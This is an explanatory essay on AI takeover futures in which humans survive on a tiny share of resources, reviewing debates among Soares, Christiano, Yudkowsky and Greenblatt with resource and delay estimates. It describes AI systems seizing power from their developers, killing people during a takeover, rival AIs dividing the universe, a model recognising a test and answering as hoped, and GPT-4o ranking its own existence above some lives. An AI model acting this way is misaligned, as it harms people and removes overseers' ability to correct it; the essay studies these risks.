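# AI futures that keep humans alive on a tiny share of resources

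## The scenario and where the worry comes from

Writers on the risks of advanced AI mostly discuss two outcomes, human extinction and continued human control. In a third, AI systems take power and humans survive, but nearly everything else within reach serves purposes that humans did not choose. Some researchers consider this a serious possibility because keeping humans alive would take almost none of a powerful AI's resources. Others respond that humanity could survive without individual people faring well. Conservation can preserve a fish species for centuries while doing nothing for any single fish, and an AI might keep humans in the same way.

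Suppose AI systems seized power decades ago. No government can command them, and no army or engineer can switch them off. A few billion people still live on Earth, in a climate that the AI systems keep tolerable for humans. (In another version, people no longer have bodies, and digital copies of their brains run on a computer built from an asteroid.) The people may have food, medicine and company, and may even live better than most people do now. Elsewhere, machines take planets apart and enclose stars, for goals that humans did not set and cannot change. If the AI systems decided to change the arrangement, humans could not stop them.

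### Terms

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power from humans. A single system could do this, or rival AIs could divide the universe among themselves in a deal that excludes humans. The result for humans would be much the same in both cases.

The *cosmic endowment* is everything in the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually use. It is finite because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach for good. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. He thinks life from Earth could probably spread over a sphere of about a billion light years.

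Humans' *share of resources* is the fraction they get of all the matter, energy and time an AI can ever use. People in this debate write it as a millionth, a billionth or a trillionth. For scale, a millionth of a year is about half a minute, and a trillionth is about thirty millionths of a second. The figures are round guesses, meant more to convey "very little" than to describe a specific allocation plan.

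*Slight care* means giving a very small but non-zero weight to what existing weaker beings want. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, called this "kindness". Soares preferred "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other associations, and he used "pico-pseudokind" for an AI that would give a trillionth of its resources to what those beings want. The definition requires only that their wants make some difference to what the AI does, not that the AI feels warmth toward them.

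### The exchange of 2023

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Soares (2023) argued that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all life that began on Earth. He reasoned that living things contain energy the AI could use, and that it could harvest both them and the Sun. Even if it left living things alone, the Earth would freeze without sunlight. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, and Soares thought the first would find it easier to dismantle humanity than to guard against the second.

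He then discussed animals that humans have not wiped out. Cows survive, he argued, largely because people cannot yet turn their material into something more useful. Horse numbers fell dramatically once cars arrived, and the horses that remain are there because some people like having them around. Soares accepted that an AI would likewise not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed whatever else it could make out of them. But he denied that anyone knew how to build such an AI. Making one care even a tiny bit, he wrote, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its developers meant it to pursue.

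The comparison with animals was there from the start, at first as a reason for hope. But it already had a weakness, since horses kept alive because people like them live in the numbers, places and breeds that suit those people.

Christiano replied underneath the essay, guessing that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He argued that with so little at stake, the energy in the biosphere hardly matters, and even a very weak preference for or against humans would decide what the AI did. His reply moved the dispute from what an AI needs to what it cares about. He still thought a takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people, and said he would want to prevent one even if it killed nobody.

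Soares conceded that he was not arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid, in an alien zoo, or, with luck, around a star of its own. He had not thought much about which was more likely, because none of them mattered much to him compared with securing the cosmic endowment.

That reply annoyed some readers. One objected that the argument had changed from "the AI will kill us" to "it would be pretty bad even if the AI did not". Another saw a problem of honesty. Most people, this reader argued, care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so anyone who thinks survival is quite possible should not predict certain death. The reader compared such predictions to climate activists' claims that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares rejected the charge and added a note to the top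 of the essay saying that it dealt only with an indifferent AI. He agreed that he should not say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would be confined to the solar system forever with primitive technology, an outcome he considered improbable. His critic answered that the small-share outcome need not be so limited, since providing advanced technology and some room beyond the solar system would also take little of the AI's resources.

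People who control almost none of the universe's resources could still be very rich by any standard humans have known, though a small share of the cosmic endowment is easy to confuse with poverty. We can't tell from the size of the share alone whether they would be rich.

Later in 2023 Soares published a second essay, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free". He used "cosmopolitan values" to mean the wish that all minds, however alien, should get what they want. He was answering people who suspected him of prejudice in favour of humans. He said he shared their wide sympathies, and that those sympathies are themselves a human value, which an AI would not pick up merely by being intelligent.

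Christiano granted that narrow claim but wrote that he wanted to "keep picking a fight" about a related one, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them. As evidence, he said that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can't make them care. Soares doubted that people care in quite that way, and used fish to explain why. After several rounds, he said the exchange had made it seem somewhat more plausible to him that a badly built AI would keep existing humans alive and warp them in some direction it preferred.

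The worry took its present form when Soares allowed that humans might live. Until then, the two men had mostly argued about whether humans would live at all, but now the question became what condition they would live in.

### Endangered species

A commenter in the same thread stated the worry most plainly. Soares had guessed that most of the ways an AI might "care" about weaker beings would still end with the humans dead. The commenter disagreed, arguing that the wish not to die, or at least not to die out as a species, is so simple and so deep in people that almost any way an AI measured human desires should detect it. But the commenter still saw plenty of room in such futures for disappointment or for suffering on a vast scale, and noted that people often do a great deal to protect endangered species while doing "diddly-squat" for what the individual animals want.

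This is weak evidence. It is an aside in a forum comment, it rests on the behaviour of one species, and nothing in it shows that an AI would resemble a wildlife agency. Still, it reveals a gap in the argument based on how few resources humans would need. An AI could follow the instruction "humans should not go extinct" without ever trying to give each human what that human wants. The first goal is short to state and an observer can check it by counting, while the second is much longer to spell out, full of conflicts, and hard to check from outside.

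Even if all of Christiano's figures are right, we can't infer from them whether humans would live well. If keeping humans alive takes almost no resources, keeping them well takes almost none either, so a powerful AI that kept them badly would not be doing it to save resources. Their treatment would depend on what exactly the AI cared about.

Another participant raised a related point with Christiano, arguing that people who hear that a misaligned AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone will assume that things turn out all right in the other half of cases. The participant did not assume this, and so thought the statement was not alarming enough.

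### The dispute since 2024

The argument resumed in September 2024, after Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published an essay arguing that superintelligent AIs would not leave even a little sunlight for Earth. The replies seemed likely to repeat earlier arguments. On 24 September, a forum member who felt that something in the earlier exchange was still unresolved opened a thread to collect the best arguments for and against AIs being slightly "nice". By the end of the month, people were also debating whether humans could trick a hostile AI into sparing them.

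A year later, in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a large online supplement that answers readers' questions chapter by chapter. *Its Favorite Things*, the part that accompanies chapter 5, responds to hopes that a superintelligence might turn out well for humans by default. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their answer on the claims that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little.

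In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the human drive to protect nature as spotty, and not only because it loses out when money is short. People rally to save the panda but let the giant earwig disappear, because the panda appeals to other things they care about. The 2023 commenter had granted that the species would survive but worried about its members. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would be among the species an AI chose to protect. Both problems could arise together, and an AI fond of something about humans might preserve only that feature.

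Under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that extinction is "overwhelmingly more likely". They discuss survival scenarios to explain why they find them improbable and why most would be catastrophes anyway, but they do not want these niche cases to distract from the main forecast. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. The warning is right, they argue, even if a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend's life but leave him paralysed from the neck down. They add that if even the miracles turn out like that, the case against drinking is stronger.

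The analogy is hard to fault as advice on whether to build such an AI, and Christiano's own concern about AI risk did not depend much on the odds of survival either. But it assumes that survival would be a rare miracle, which is what the two sides dispute. That assumption rests on the claim that AIs will not care about humans even slightly. A reader who thinks there is a fair chance that AIs will care slightly cannot dismiss survival as a minor possibility, whatever that implies for policy. Soares's shift in 2023 does not quite contradict the later verdict, since he had said only that the survive-and-be-warped outcome had a probability of "at least 1 in 1000", which is compatible with extinction being far more likely.

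### Neither extinction nor control

One reader of the 2023 essay was surprised to learn that many participants did not expect everyone to die. The reader asked whether "P(doom)", the community's shorthand for the probability of disaster, meant the chance of an AI with the wrong goals, the chance that everybody dies, or the chance of bad outcomes in general. People had been using it for all three. A future in which humans survive on a tiny share of resources counts as doom under the first meaning but not the second, and whether it counts under the third depends on how the humans live.

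People disagree about whether some borderline outcomes count as survival or extinction. Soares said he would not count it as survival if an AI built an optimised facsimile of humans, and he thought most people would call it death if their bodies perished and a stored copy of their brains was later run in a simulation. Others in the debate count more outcomes as survival.

The scenario also differs from a future in which humans keep real power. People on a preserved Earth might live comfortably and run their own parliaments and courts without interference, but AI systems would still decide what happened everywhere else and whether the parliaments could go on meeting. This condition is called *permanent disempowerment*, meaning that humans survive but never regain a say over more than a small part of the future. It would be a different case if humans were free to refuse but chose to leave most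 of the universe to other minds.

How much humanity would lose depends partly on what those other minds would do with the rest of the resources. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the galaxies a superintelligence reshaped would probably be "empty and lifeless places", since the AI might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds. Someone who expects those galaxies to hold a rich alien civilisation will find a small human share easier to accept. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares also state flatly that AIs caring about humans a little "would not be good" for the humans.

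Whether they are right depends first on which "humans" an AI would keep: the people now alive, a breeding population, stored records of brains, or some altered creature it preferred. It also depends on who decides what counts as helping humans, since in this scenario humans do not. Other questions are how well an individual life would go, whether it could be worse than death, and what humanity would have lost if the people were content.

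## What keeping humans would cost, and what a tiny share buys

Christiano gave no derivation for his guess that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone, but we can check it roughly. An AI that spared humans would give up some sunlight, matter and time, and we can estimate each loss using geometry and cosmology.

### Sunlight and matter

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light reaches Earth's distance, it has spread over a sphere with a radius *d* of about 150 million kilometres and an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where *R* is its own radius, about 6,400 kilometres. With both lengths in metres, the fraction that Earth receives is

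πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

An AI that wanted all of the Sun's light could build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around the star. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy the AI collected by 4.5 parts in ten billion, if the gap followed Earth around its orbit and let out only the light that would have landed there.

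Yudkowsky noted in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of 8 billion people use about 800 gigawatts. That is two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, which is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Feeding people would take more sunlight than this, because most of the light that falls on a field is lost in growing food. But even if each person had a megawatt for food, housing and everything else, ten thousand times what the body uses, the total would be less than 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth now.

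That budget also has room for guards. Soares had argued that an AI would find it easier to dismantle humanity than to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of advanced AI, disagreed in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thought that several superintelligent police per human would use few resources compared with what the humans eat. The guards would be copies of systems the AIs already used everywhere else, and they could also run the human habitat. But they must succeed for as long as the humans last, perhaps billions of years, and a single failure might be enough to let people build a rival. That risk is hard to quantify, though guards who control every computer that humans can touch start with a large advantage.

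The Sun may be worth more to an AI as raw material than as a source of light. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay from 2025, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. The physical limit on a computer's speed rises with its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI that took the Sun apart to build computers would leave Earth in the dark, so keeping Earth as it is could mean giving up the whole star as raw material.

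Even a whole star would be a tiny share of the available resources. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that the region humans could still affect contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so one star is at most about a billionth of a trillionth of the total.

In the long run, then, neither the light nor the matter is worth much. But the AI would start with the Earth and the Sun, and its main loss from having to work around them would be the time lost to slower first steps.

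### Delay

Space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach any galaxy that is now less than 16.5 billion light years away. Beyond that distance, which astronomers call the event horizon, the gap ahead of the light grows too fast for it ever to arrive. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field, a long exposure of a small patch of sky, have already crossed the horizon. Telescopes can still see them because the light arriving now left them long ago.

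Galaxies keep crossing the boundary, so a civilisation that sets out later will reach fewer of them. According to Ord, the radius of the reachable region shrinks by about one light year per year, measured in today's distances. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times as large, at 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, each year. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The loss comes to about 3 galaxies a year out of some 20 billion.

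*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that the loss of three galaxies for each year of delay should be judged relative to the total, and that by this measure the loss is slow. A year's wait would be worth it if it raised a civilisation's chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. An AI could reason the same way about its own expansion.

Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly guessed that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion and a year's delay one part in 5 billion. Both figures lie between a billionth and a trillionth, so Christiano's range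 is right if the guesses about delay are. Those guesses are the least certain part of the calculation, because nobody has worked out in detail how an AI would industrialise the solar system or how much Earth would get in its way.

Christiano thought the delay would come from avoiding damage to the climate. If an AI developed as fast as it could, its industry would wreck the climate and kill many people as a side effect. He found this more plausible and more important than the Dyson sphere. To avoid it, the AI would have to build more slowly or do its most polluting work away from Earth.

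Soares, quoting a figure from memory, wrote that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to the same area in a day. If that holds for the whole planet, an AI that already collected all of Earth's sunlight would save about ten days by burning every living thing. Those ten days would gain it about five trillionths of the reachable universe. Once it had enclosed the Sun, it would collect the same energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

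These results don't depend much on how fast an AI could travel. Ships at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter, but Ord finds that the proportion lost to each year of delay is almost the same at any speed above 2 per cent of the speed of light. Stars also burn while the AI waits, but they radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, so an AI that found another way to get energy out of matter would lose little. The weakest assumption is probably the cosmology. Ord relies on the standard model, in which the expansion of the universe accelerates for ever, and warns that the limits might not hold if the acceleration stopped. In that case the AI would presumably lose less by waiting.

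### Sparing the Earth, or only the people

"Keeping humans" can mean several things, and they have different prices. The dearest in Greenblatt's ordering is to spare the Earth, in the sense of avoiding catastrophic damage to its environment. He thinks that this would probably still cost less than a billionth of the AI's resources. It would be cheaper to boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and keep people alive in shelters. Cheapest of all would be to scan people's brains and keep only uploads, digital copies that run on a computer, for something like a trillionth or even less. (Whether an upload counts as survival is a separate dispute.)

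A billionth of the resources is equivalent to a five-year delay, and a trillionth to a delay of less than two days. If the AI had the machines ready, it might be able to scan everyone and then proceed at full speed within the shorter delay, but leaving the oceans alone would exceed it.

Each of these options would take a negligible share of the resources of an AI that owns billions of galaxies. But an AI that cared about humans only very slightly might still choose between them by how much they need. If it were willing to give up a hundred-billionth share, that would be enough for the uploads but might not be enough for the Earth. People who are reassured by how little human survival requires tend to picture everyone still living on Earth, which is the option that needs the most resources.

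### What a trillionth buys

If an AI gave humans a trillionth of its resources, they would get between one billion and a hundred billion stars. This estimate uses Ord's range of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars and assumes that the AI reaches all of them and that a share of resources is a share of stars. If 8 billion living people divided their stars equally, eight people would share each star at the low end, and each person would own about twelve at the high end.

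| Share of the reachable universe | Delay that would cost an AI as much | Stars per living person |
|---|---|---|
| A trillionth | Less than two days | One-eighth to 12 |
| A billionth | 5 years | 125 to 12,500 |
| A millionth | 5,000 years | 125,000 to 12.5 million |

Power gives a better sense of the wealth involved. Ord estimates that the starlight of the whole affectable region amounts to about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts today. If people split a trillionth of that starlight equally, each would get about 5 × 10²⁴ watts, roughly 400 billion times what all of humanity has now. If the AI's ships reached only a tenth of the speed of light, each person would still get about 400 million times what humanity has now.

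Christiano applied the same fraction to the present economy. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, or roughly a millionth of a cent for each of 8 billion people. He used the figure to show how little he was asking of an AI, since human societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods that most of their members doubt exist. But the phrase "a trillionth" misleads, because most people have only known the economy of one planet, and a trillionth of that is almost nothing.

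A tiny share therefore need not mean poverty, with two qualifications. The first is population growth. If each person started with 400 billion times the power all of humanity uses today, and the population doubled every fifty years, power per person would fall to today's average in about 3,600 years. People on a fixed share stay rich only if they, or the AI, limit the population.

The other is that how much the AI gives up and how much the humans receive are separate quantities. An AI could delay its expansion by a month, lose one part in 60 billion by doing so, and leave people only the Earth they already had. Even then they would have the planet's sunlight, which is more than ten thousand times the power humanity uses today. Or it could lose almost as much through delay and keep them in a shelter with barely enough to eat. Calculations of this kind can't settle whether a small share would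 wrong people who were comfortable on it.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky's MIRI essay argues that we can't conclude a superintelligence would leave Earth alone just because Earth is such a small part of the solar system. His example is Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, whose fortune he put at $170 billion. Earth receives 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Yudkowsky says Arnault would refuse a stranger who asked for $77, even though he would never notice the money was gone.

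Yudkowsky later explained how narrow the point was. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but his desire to do so would explain the purchase almost entirely, and the size of his fortune would explain very little. He also could not spend $77 on every conceivable purpose, because he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion of them.

Some people hope that humans could keep their sunlight by trading with the AI. They appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example with hot dogs and buns, trade cuts the efficient country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the inefficient country's from 50 to 45, while both eat the same amount as before. But the law only compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger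 country takes the weaker one's land. To be worth keeping as trading partners, humans would have to turn Earth's sunlight into more of what the AI values than the AI could make from the same light alone. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and he is surely right about a mature superintelligence that could build any worker it wanted.

Readers criticized the analogy when *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* appeared on LessWrong. Arnault does give to charity, and one reader put his gifts at around $100 million, over a million times the $77 in the analogy. Another observed that anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. A third pointed out that giving $77 to every person alive would bankrupt Arnault, whereas there is only one Earth to spare. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already have, which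 seems more modest than asking for a gift.

One reader answered with a speech by an imaginary future AI, GPT-100, which complained that if it gave humans an Earth, every earlier generation of AI would want one too, and asked why the humans' claim was better than theirs. The same reader thought that Arnault's charity, such as his gift towards rebuilding Notre-Dame, mostly reflected his own wish for status. Others replied that humans are unusual among the causes an AI could support, because they started the process that led to the AI and because they already exist, so the AI has to do something about them.

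None of this settles how an AI would choose, and the example of one rich man is poor evidence either way. Yudkowsky's narrow claim still holds. The small share of resources needed to keep humans alive is not in itself a reason for an AI to do it. Christiano never said it was. He relied on an AI having a weak preference for keeping humans alive, and whether it would have even that is a separate question.

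The essay also assumes that an AI would want every last bit of the light. Yudkowsky expects AIs trained on harder and harder problems to become as relentless as the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A reader replied that the Go program AlphaGo, once sure of winning, would play careless moves and finish half a point ahead, because it was trained to win and not to win by a lot. An AI with a goal it could completely achieve might likewise have no use for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with a messy collection of goals would still want more energy if more would always help with even one of them. That is a good reason not to count on an AI being satisfied with less, but even the greediest AI would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light by leaving Earth its sunlight.

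### Impatience, races and war

The estimates so far assume that an AI values a galaxy settled in ten billion years as much as one settled tomorrow. An impatient AI would value the later galaxy less. Suppose its discount rate was 1 per cent a year, so that it valued anything a year away at 99 per cent of the same thing today. A month's delay would then lose it about 0.08 per cent of everything it hoped for, some fifty million times the loss that follows from Ord's figure. Greenblatt thinks a very weak motive might fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than one part in a million. Even an AI that was extraordinarily patient by human standards, with a discount rate of just over 0.001 per cent a year, would lose one part in a million from a month's delay.

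He replies that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant empire and more reason to accept whatever deal humans offer it now. This is fair, but it helps only before a takeover. If an impatient AI did seize power, any method of keeping humans alive that slowed it down would no longer be a small sacrifice. It would have a strong reason to prefer the quickest method, which could mean scanning people or moving them into shelters while it built around them.

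An AI competing with other AIs might have to give up even more to keep humans alive. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth. By the end of the month, its rival is twice as big. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their strength, the one that paused gets a third instead of half. It has lost a sixth of the universe, even though the two together have lost almost nothing. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

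The obvious remedy is for the AIs to agree to work around the Earth. If two AIs did, each would give up only part of a tiny amount of resources, and even an AI with no interest in humans might join in exchange for a little compensation. Greenblatt therefore counts races as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting humans would take a substantial part of any one AI's resources. Nobody knows how well rival superintelligences could make and enforce such agreements. Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. On that view, races add little to the resources needed to keep humans alive, and his pessimism has to rest on what the winner would want.

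Sparing people during a takeover also adds to the risk that they defeat the AI. If leaving humans alive lowered its chance of winning by just one in a million, the expected loss would be a millionth of everything it stood to gain, or 60,000 times the loss from a month's delay. Christiano considered this negligible for a very powerful AI but serious for a weak one, which might make threats and carry them out, or find that killing people was the only reliable way to be safe from them. Greenblatt agrees that a tiny motive to spare people probably wouldn't save many lives at this stage. He guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover would kill about a quarter of humanity on average. Mass killing might not always be in an AI's interest, because it would have a reason to hold back while it still needed human allies.

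### Very small priorities

Even a patient AI with no rivals might care slightly about humans and never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals that have little to do with their other work. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and cares about a cause enough to give it a trillionth of that income has five millionths of a cent to give. The time needed to decide how to spend it would be worth more than that, so the person reasonably does nothing.

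An AI would be in a different position, because a trillionth of the reachable universe is at least a billion stars, which is enough resources for any amount of planning. It also couldn't forget about humans, who would be living on the first planet it wanted to use. If it was already planning an enormous industrial expansion in detail, one more constraint might add little difficulty. Greenblatt calls it "plausible but unlikely" that AIs would have a slight wish to keep humans alive, understand that they had it, and still not act on it.

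Timing could matter more than forgetfulness. A LessWrong reader imagined an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival in an economy that was quickly taking the Earth apart. Air, food and shelter would then be complicated products that somebody had to make, and a dollar might not cover them. They would still take only a tiny share of the universe's resources, as the megawatt for each person shows. But if the AI put off the decision, it would have to build replacements for whoever was still alive, when it could have protected what was already there by deciding early.

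Greenblatt put the chance that a small motive to keep humans alive would fail because of things like impatience, races or neglect at around 20 per cent. He lowered it to perhaps 15 per cent because some AIs might care about humans much more than slightly. He described his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The discount rate is probably the number to worry about most, since a change too small to notice in human affairs can make the loss from waiting many thousands of times larger.

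## Why a powerful AI might keep humans

Greenblatt estimates a 15 to 20 per cent chance that a small motive to keep humans would fail, assuming an AI had one. An AI might have such a motive because it cared a little about what humans want, because somebody else would give it something in return for sparing them, or because it had some use for them. The humans would lead different lives in each case, since an AI that wanted people to get what they want would treat them very differently from one that was storing them to trade.

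### Slight care

In 2023, Christiano argued that a powerful AI might care slightly about humans, much as people care slightly about cows. He wrote that people care a little whether actual cows get what they want, not just about having cow-shaped objects around, and that they don't kill cows for arbitrarily small gains. He thought it safe to say that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to the wishes of whatever weak beings exist. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that an AI would give less than a trillionth, which is over a million times less than his estimate for humans, the only minds of their kind that anyone has observed.

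Human kindness is weak evidence that AIs would be kind, because humans are only one example. The evidence would be weaker still if humans asked about kindness only because they are kind, just as a species that loves art might expect its AIs to love art. Christiano denied that the question is biased in this way, since any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would spare it. His argument addresses the bias but not the problem of having only one example.

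Christiano also expected an AI's preferences to be messy. A mind that wants many loosely related things has more chances to want something that favours weaker beings. If it had a thousand independent wants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring weaker beings, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Independence is the weak assumption, since a single training process might shape all the wants in the same direction. But he saw little reason for either evolution or training to remove so small a concern, because acting on it takes very few resources. Whether it appears at all would then depend on quirks of how minds form, which nobody understands well.

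As Christiano summarised it, Yudkowsky replied that human kindness rests on a series of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours and weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly. Most of the people near them were allies. They understood others through empathy, using their own minds as a model. Religion and a belief in objective morality added to the effect. Natural selection also had little time to change humans after they became clever enough to calculate when kindness benefited them. Aliens might have gone through something similar, but AI training has none of this history. Christiano read Yudkowsky as giving aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being nice and AIs about zero.

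Christiano thought the list undermined the conclusion. If ten ordinary facts about humans each made them kinder, other minds would have their own ordinary facts, and some of those would make them kinder too. He could easily write a similar list for AIs. Developers train them in settings that reward kindness to humans, on text written by humans who are known to be kind, and everyone expects them to seem kind. He wrote that putting the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans at about zero "seems like a joke", though he was willing to put it at 50 per cent or somewhat lower.

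The odds that an AI would be kind depend heavily on how the accidents behind kindness combine. Suppose each of ten factors independently has an even chance of turning up in another kind of mind. One such mind in 1,024 would be kind if kindness needs all ten factors, but all but one in 1,024 would be if any single factor is enough. Christiano assumed something close to the second case, because the factors on Yudkowsky's list look like separate influences that add up. He is probably right about the list, but we can't tell from a list based on humans how the factors would combine in a machine.

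One opposing argument partly persuaded Christiano. Evolution shaped humans while they were stupid and more or less stopped once they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes clever. Such a system could learn exactly when kindness does not benefit it. Christiano replied that this matters only if kindness is a disadvantage in training, but he agreed that long training on tasks where kindness is a serious disadvantage would eventually remove it.

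Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, could imagine an AI of roughly human ability that cared about existing weak beings, but he did not expect that concern to survive much further thought. He compared this to how someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Later people do nothing for them because they no longer believe that "gods" describes anything real, and a superintelligence might come to think the same of "existing weak beings and their preferences". It might also care about some idealised version of a human and have little interest in the people it actually found.

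Christiano treated this as a prediction about what humans would do if they thought for a very long time, and he did not believe they would drop 99 per cent of their concern for existing creatures. Greenblatt also expected most people to want to preserve anyone who didn't want to die. The comparison with gods is also weaker than it looks, because people stopped making offerings when they concluded that the gods did not exist, whereas billions of humans would exist and could object to an AI's decision.

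These arguments reflect a disagreement about how AI training goes wrong. If training gives an AI a distorted version of what its developers wanted, the AI could easily keep some concern for humans. If training instead produces a goal that merely happened to yield good behaviour for a while, there is no reason for that goal to involve humans at all. Participants in the 2024 discussion thought that Christiano's side mostly pictured the first kind of failure and MIRI's side the second.

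Even an AI that cared about people might do very little for them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1, each star it uses itself as a gain of 1,000, and each star it gives to humans as a gain of 10. It would sacrifice the solar system to avoid killing 8 billion people, because it would count their deaths as equal to losing 8 million stars. But it would never give those people a star, since it gains a hundred times more by using the star itself. They would get only what they needed to survive, though they might live happily on that.

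The reader thought that such an AI would slow its expansion to spare people, but with these numbers it would wait only about twenty minutes. At the low end of Ord's count of reachable stars, a month's delay loses about 17 billion of them, roughly two for every living person, and the imagined AI values a life at a thousandth of a star. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each life about 2,000 times as highly, and it could still refuse to give anybody a star. The reader picked the values only as an illustration, but they show that an AI's reluctance to kill people is separate from its wish to enrich them.

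### Experiments on language models

Christiano's reasons for AIs to be kind largely describe how companies make language models, so researchers can look for slight care in those models now. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then gave each outcome a score so that the scores best predicted the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. The scores also implied exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, weighted people's lives differently by country, and its choices put its own existence above some humans' lives.

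Neither finding implies a weight anywhere near as low as a trillionth. An AI that ranked people unfairly might still spare all of them. The method also has a weakness, because a model forced to pick one of two options will produce a ranking even if it has no settled view. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested models with surveys of cultural values and found that the answers shifted with the format of the questions.

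Participants in the 2024 thread drew opposite conclusions from language models in general. One pointed out that a model trained only to predict human writing can produce roughly the range of kindness found in that writing, and that further training to be helpful and harmless seems to move it towards the kind end. Another replied that a model's friendly words come from a process nothing like the one that produces a person's, and doubted that the models of the time had preferences in the relevant sense.

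Even if such results are sound, it is hard to infer from them how a far more capable AI would behave. Developers might train the later system mainly on difficult tasks, which could strengthen its drive for power and weaken any habit of consideration. It could also revise its own concepts, as Habryka feared, or recognise a test and give the answers its developers hoped for. If it seized power, that would itself be evidence against its concern for humans, since it would have acted against the people who trained it to be considerate. The experiments are weak evidence that training leaves some trace of concern for humans, but they provide almost no evidence about whether that trace would last.

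### Competition among AIs

One participant in the 2024 thread thought that even if the first powerful AIs cared slightly about humans, such "minute slivers of caring" would be particularly likely to wear away. The participant expected an explosion in the number of AI systems, many of them built by other AIs. These systems would vary in how much they cared about humans and how careful they were about what they built. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that were also good at it, would spread. After many generations, whatever values had helped them win would shape the universe.

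Greenblatt replied that competition need not select against AIs that care about humans. An AI with any plans for the distant future has a reason to seek power now. If it hoped to help humans later, it could compete as hard as any rival and spend a little on them once it was secure. Competition would then favour patient and skilled AIs, whatever their goals.

The participant had allowed for this but expected the earliest AIs to be short-sighted and inconsistent, much as people are. Competition among such AIs would favor some desires over others, while among later, more strategic AIs it would mainly favor better planning. So whether slight care for humans survives depends on how many generations pass before AIs can plan for the very long run or make agreements that end the competition.

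A rough calculation supports Greenblatt. Growing from a kilogram of machinery to the mass of 10²³ Suns takes about 177 doublings. If one of two families of AIs gave up a millionth of its growth rate throughout for the sake of humans, it would end up smaller than the other by only one part in 8,000. Competition for resources can therefore do little to eliminate such a small concern for humans.

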